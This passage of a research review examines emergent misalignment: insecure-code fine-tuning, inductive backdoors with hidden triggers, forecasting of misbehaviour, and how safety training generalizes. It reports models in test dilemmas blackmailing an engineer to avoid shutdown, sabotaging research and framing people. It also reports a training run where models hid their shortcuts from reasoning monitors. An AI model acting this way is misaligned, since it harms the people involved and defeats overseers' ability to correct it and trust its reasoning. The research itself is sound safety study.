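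A Twitter user called Will soon objected that the team had deliberately trained the model to undermine human interests, so that broader misalignment was "fairly straightforward". This is close to the criticism of CoinRun, but it comes from an outsider. Evans replied with the survey's finding that researchers who didn't know the results had not expected them. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange, thought most people who claimed to have expected the result were misremembering what they had believed.

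Still, the survey is modest evidence. Evans calls it a "little survey" and gives an overall verdict, but not the number of respondents or any scores. The most surprising details were also the most specific. A model is bound to be less likely to praise Hitler than to become misaligned in some way, so a respondent could have half expected the general effect and still found the details astonishing.

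Researchers are also poor at predicting experimental results in general. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts in natural language processing predicted which idea would work better in each of 45 pairs of research ideas from their own fields. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. So researchers' surprise at emergent misalignment doesn't show that it was unusually hard to foresee.

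But the criticism holds that the outcome follows from the design, which is a stronger claim than that someone might have guessed it, and here people who could read the design didn't predict the outcome. Will's argument also applies equally to Qwen, so it doesn't explain why Qwen shows so much less of the effect than GPT-4o.

### Designed data

Betley and colleagues designed, or at least chose, training examples with hidden security holes, much as researchers put the cheese in the corner of the maze. A critic can say that harmful training produced a harmful model and that the experimenters then asked the questions that would reveal it.

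The cases differ in what the designers knew. The maze experimenters built the training around a particular proxy. Mowshowitz's post describes a team that chose the code but not the opinions about humanity that came with it. The team came across a hint of this effect during other research and then checked whether it was real.

Once others knew about the effect, they could produce it on purpose. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after training on bad advice in many fields, and none after training on good advice in the same fields. The effect therefore looks like a dependable consequence of the data, which makes new demonstrations of it less surprising.

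Other results in the same paper support the critic on how common the failure is. Models trained on data that people had written naturally, rather than on synthetic bad advice, became broadly misaligned only if training left them slightly incoherent or if they were slightly misaligned beforehand. After insecure-code training, 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. As with the coin in 2% of levels, a small amount of contrary evidence had a large effect.

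### Why the broad lesson wins

In his talk, Evans suggests that the training pushes a model towards malice in one area while nothing pushes against malice elsewhere. This explains how a model could become malicious in general, but not why it would, since nothing pushes it towards malice elsewhere either.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field only, but that this required adding a penalty for changing its behaviour in other fields. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment. The general solution fit the training examples better for the same amount of change to the model, and it was more stable when the researchers slightly disturbed the weights. In this measurable sense, being harmful in general is simpler for these models than being harmful only about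 medicine, although it sounds like a more drastic change.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* offers a compatible explanation. It identifies patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a misaligned persona, and shows that changing those patterns can raise or lower the misalignment. A model trained on a lot of text about villains already has a compact way to represent someone who would hide a security hole, and it takes on that character's other traits as well.

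Giordani argues instead in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion may well contribute, and it would fit the results from training on odd but harmless data. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Evans reports the effect in models not yet trained on human preferences, which have much less safety training to erode.

Whether emergent misalignment is goal misgeneralization depends on what the intended goal was. The model can still behave well, since 200 examples bring the good behaviour back, and that meets the requirement set by Shah and colleagues. But the training examples specify only how to handle requests for code. Judging the model's behaviour on other subjects depends on what people wanted but didn't state, as with the agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. If a company trained on such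 code without noticing the security holes, the training signal would also be wrong, and the spread to other subjects would be a second failure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* calls the phenomenon "misalignment generalization", which leaves the question open.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears on prompts outside the training subject, involves content outside that subject, and reflects a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The paper tests eight open models on eight kinds of misbehaviour and finds that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Even a correct forecast of the rate would therefore leave much of a model's behaviour unpredicted.

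### Old names for birds

Harmless training data can also lead to unexpected generalization. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other conversations as though it were the 19th century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

Every example in the dataset fits both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the 19th century would." A reader who saw the dataset might have expected the model to learn only the first rule, or at most to use old names for other animals too. The second rule makes sense in retrospect because such names mostly occur in old books, and a model that has learned from those books can account for all the examples by changing only the date it writes from.

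Another of their datasets had 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and identified no one on its own, but together they matched Hitler. After training on them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The designers plainly intended the facts to point to Hitler, so this example is closer to CoinRun than the insecure code was. But they couldn't guarantee that the model would connect the facts and then act like him.

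In a third experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film, although it had been trained only on good ones. The experimenters again knew what they were looking for, so the result doesn't indicate how often ordinary data have a background story like the one in these films.

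None of these models failed at a stated goal. Although the underspecification is the same, the term "goal misgeneralization" fits the bird experiment poorly, because the model gave the names it was trained to give and "goal" is an odd word for a belief about the date.

### Forecasts before training

By 2026 researchers knew that narrow data could have broad effects, which raises the question of whether anyone can now predict which data will. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "would training this model on this dataset produce a meaningful increase in this kind of misbehaviour?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). They then trained the models to get the answers.

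A forecaster's score is the chance of giving a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model in question, predicting itself | 0.448 |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Purpose-built system | 0.801 |

In the purpose-built system, an AI model inspects the dataset and rates how coherently and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with the frequency of that kind of misbehaviour, both in general and in the model to be trained, measured before training.

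The leading models did little better than chance, although they could read samples of the data and some were recent enough to have learned about emergent misalignment. This counts against the claim that the outcome is obvious from the design. The purpose-built system gives the claim more support, because most of its success comes from reading the dataset, and Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or of misbehaviour. But the formula's weights came from the outcomes of earlier training runs, so it predicts results by learning from experiments, as does the model that predicts which coloured shapes an agent will seek.

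Chen and colleagues did not test human forecasters. They also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in open conversation.

### The same examples, different lessons

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in how far bad behaviour spreads. They trained five models on unsafe advice in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often each gave unsafe advice there and in other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The two rates are related by approximately

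Φ⁻¹(*p*(other)) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(*p*(trained))

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β is how steeply the behaviour in the other subject rises with the behaviour in the trained one. For any pair of subjects, roughly the same line fits models of different families and sizes.

Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted the line to all the models but one and used it to predict the remaining one. The prediction explained a median of 67% of the variation (R²) in the other subject for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. This regularity would make many new results of this kind unsurprising, but it has exceptions. One model's unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine with a slope of 0.16, while the others' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. The prediction also requires knowing how the model behaves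 in the trained subject, so someone has to train the model first.

The same study shows that the examples don't fix the outcome. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues could restrict training to three of them. From medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the three earliest layers and 0.37 when they trained only the three latest. With an invented value of −0.5 for α in both cases, those slopes give:

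| Unsafe advice on medicine | On repairs, early layers trained | On repairs, late layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

Two models trained on the same examples can thus be equally unsafe on medical questions but differ on other topics. Common regularization methods, such as penalizing large weights, barely changed the slope. Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the design of the two kinds of dataset.

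Earlier training also affects how a model generalizes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, trained models on documents about how an AI system should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Brown and Young found a similar effect on a small scale in maze agents, which kept preferences from an earlier stage of training.

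### What Claude learned from safety training

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models and those of other companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model with access to a company's email might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of further training would stop this. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its misconduct over three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

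| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant doesn't misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

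(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Kutasov and colleagues were surprised that training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining opportunities for misconduct, all much like those in the tests, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on conversations in which the model only gives advice nearly eliminated it. This training also improved the model's score on a broader audit more than training on dilemmas similar to the tests did. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its intended character, misconduct rose to 19%.

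A few thousand examples of insecure code changed a model's conduct well beyond coding, but thousands of examples of good conduct hardly changed it even in nearly identical situations. Someone who had concluded from the first experiment that models always generalize broadly would have predicted the second one wrongly. Kutasov and colleagues' surprise is weaker evidence than the survey, though, because they reported their own expectations and nobody recorded them beforehand.

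They considered three explanations for the original misconduct, which correspond roughly to different diagnoses:

- **The safety training rewarded it by accident.** That would be a wrong reward.
- **It spread from other training, such as training for skills.** That could be goal misgeneralization, if the rewards there were right.
- **The safety training had gaps.** It consisted mostly of ordinary chat and didn't settle what to do when a model acts on its own with tools, so the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its original reading, including stories about dangerous AI.

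Kutasov and colleagues think the gaps are the more likely explanation. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a character from fiction. Another is that the model misbehaved less after training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

They also argue that misconduct kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which would count against the other two explanations. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reinforcement learning used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it could hardly have exposed a problem caused by training for skills.

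If gaps in the safety training are the cause, this is underspecification that nobody designed, in a product that people used. "Behave well" and "behave well in chats" earned the same reward because the safety training was nearly all chat. Kutasov and colleagues write of bad generalization and insufficient coverage. They don't use the older term "goal misgeneralization", but it would fit their account reasonably well, because the model could behave well and competently did something else. The tests were designed to tempt the model, so the 22% rate doesn't measure how often Claude would have misbehaved in ordinary use.

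### A penalty on the wrong text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

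If the signs of cheating are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it later took about 126. The number it mentioned fell slightly, from 89 to about 80, while the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46.

A similar run supports the obvious explanation. In that run, the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

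This failure was unintended, but it isn't goal misgeneralization. The developers wanted to discourage shortcuts, but in practice the penalty discouraged writing about them. A model that took a shortcut without mentioning it was doing what training rewarded, and it did so during training rather than in a new situation. Google calls the result "unverbalized reward hacking", which places the fault in the reward. It is also the least surprising of the 2026 findings, since penalizing certain words can be expected to make them rarer.
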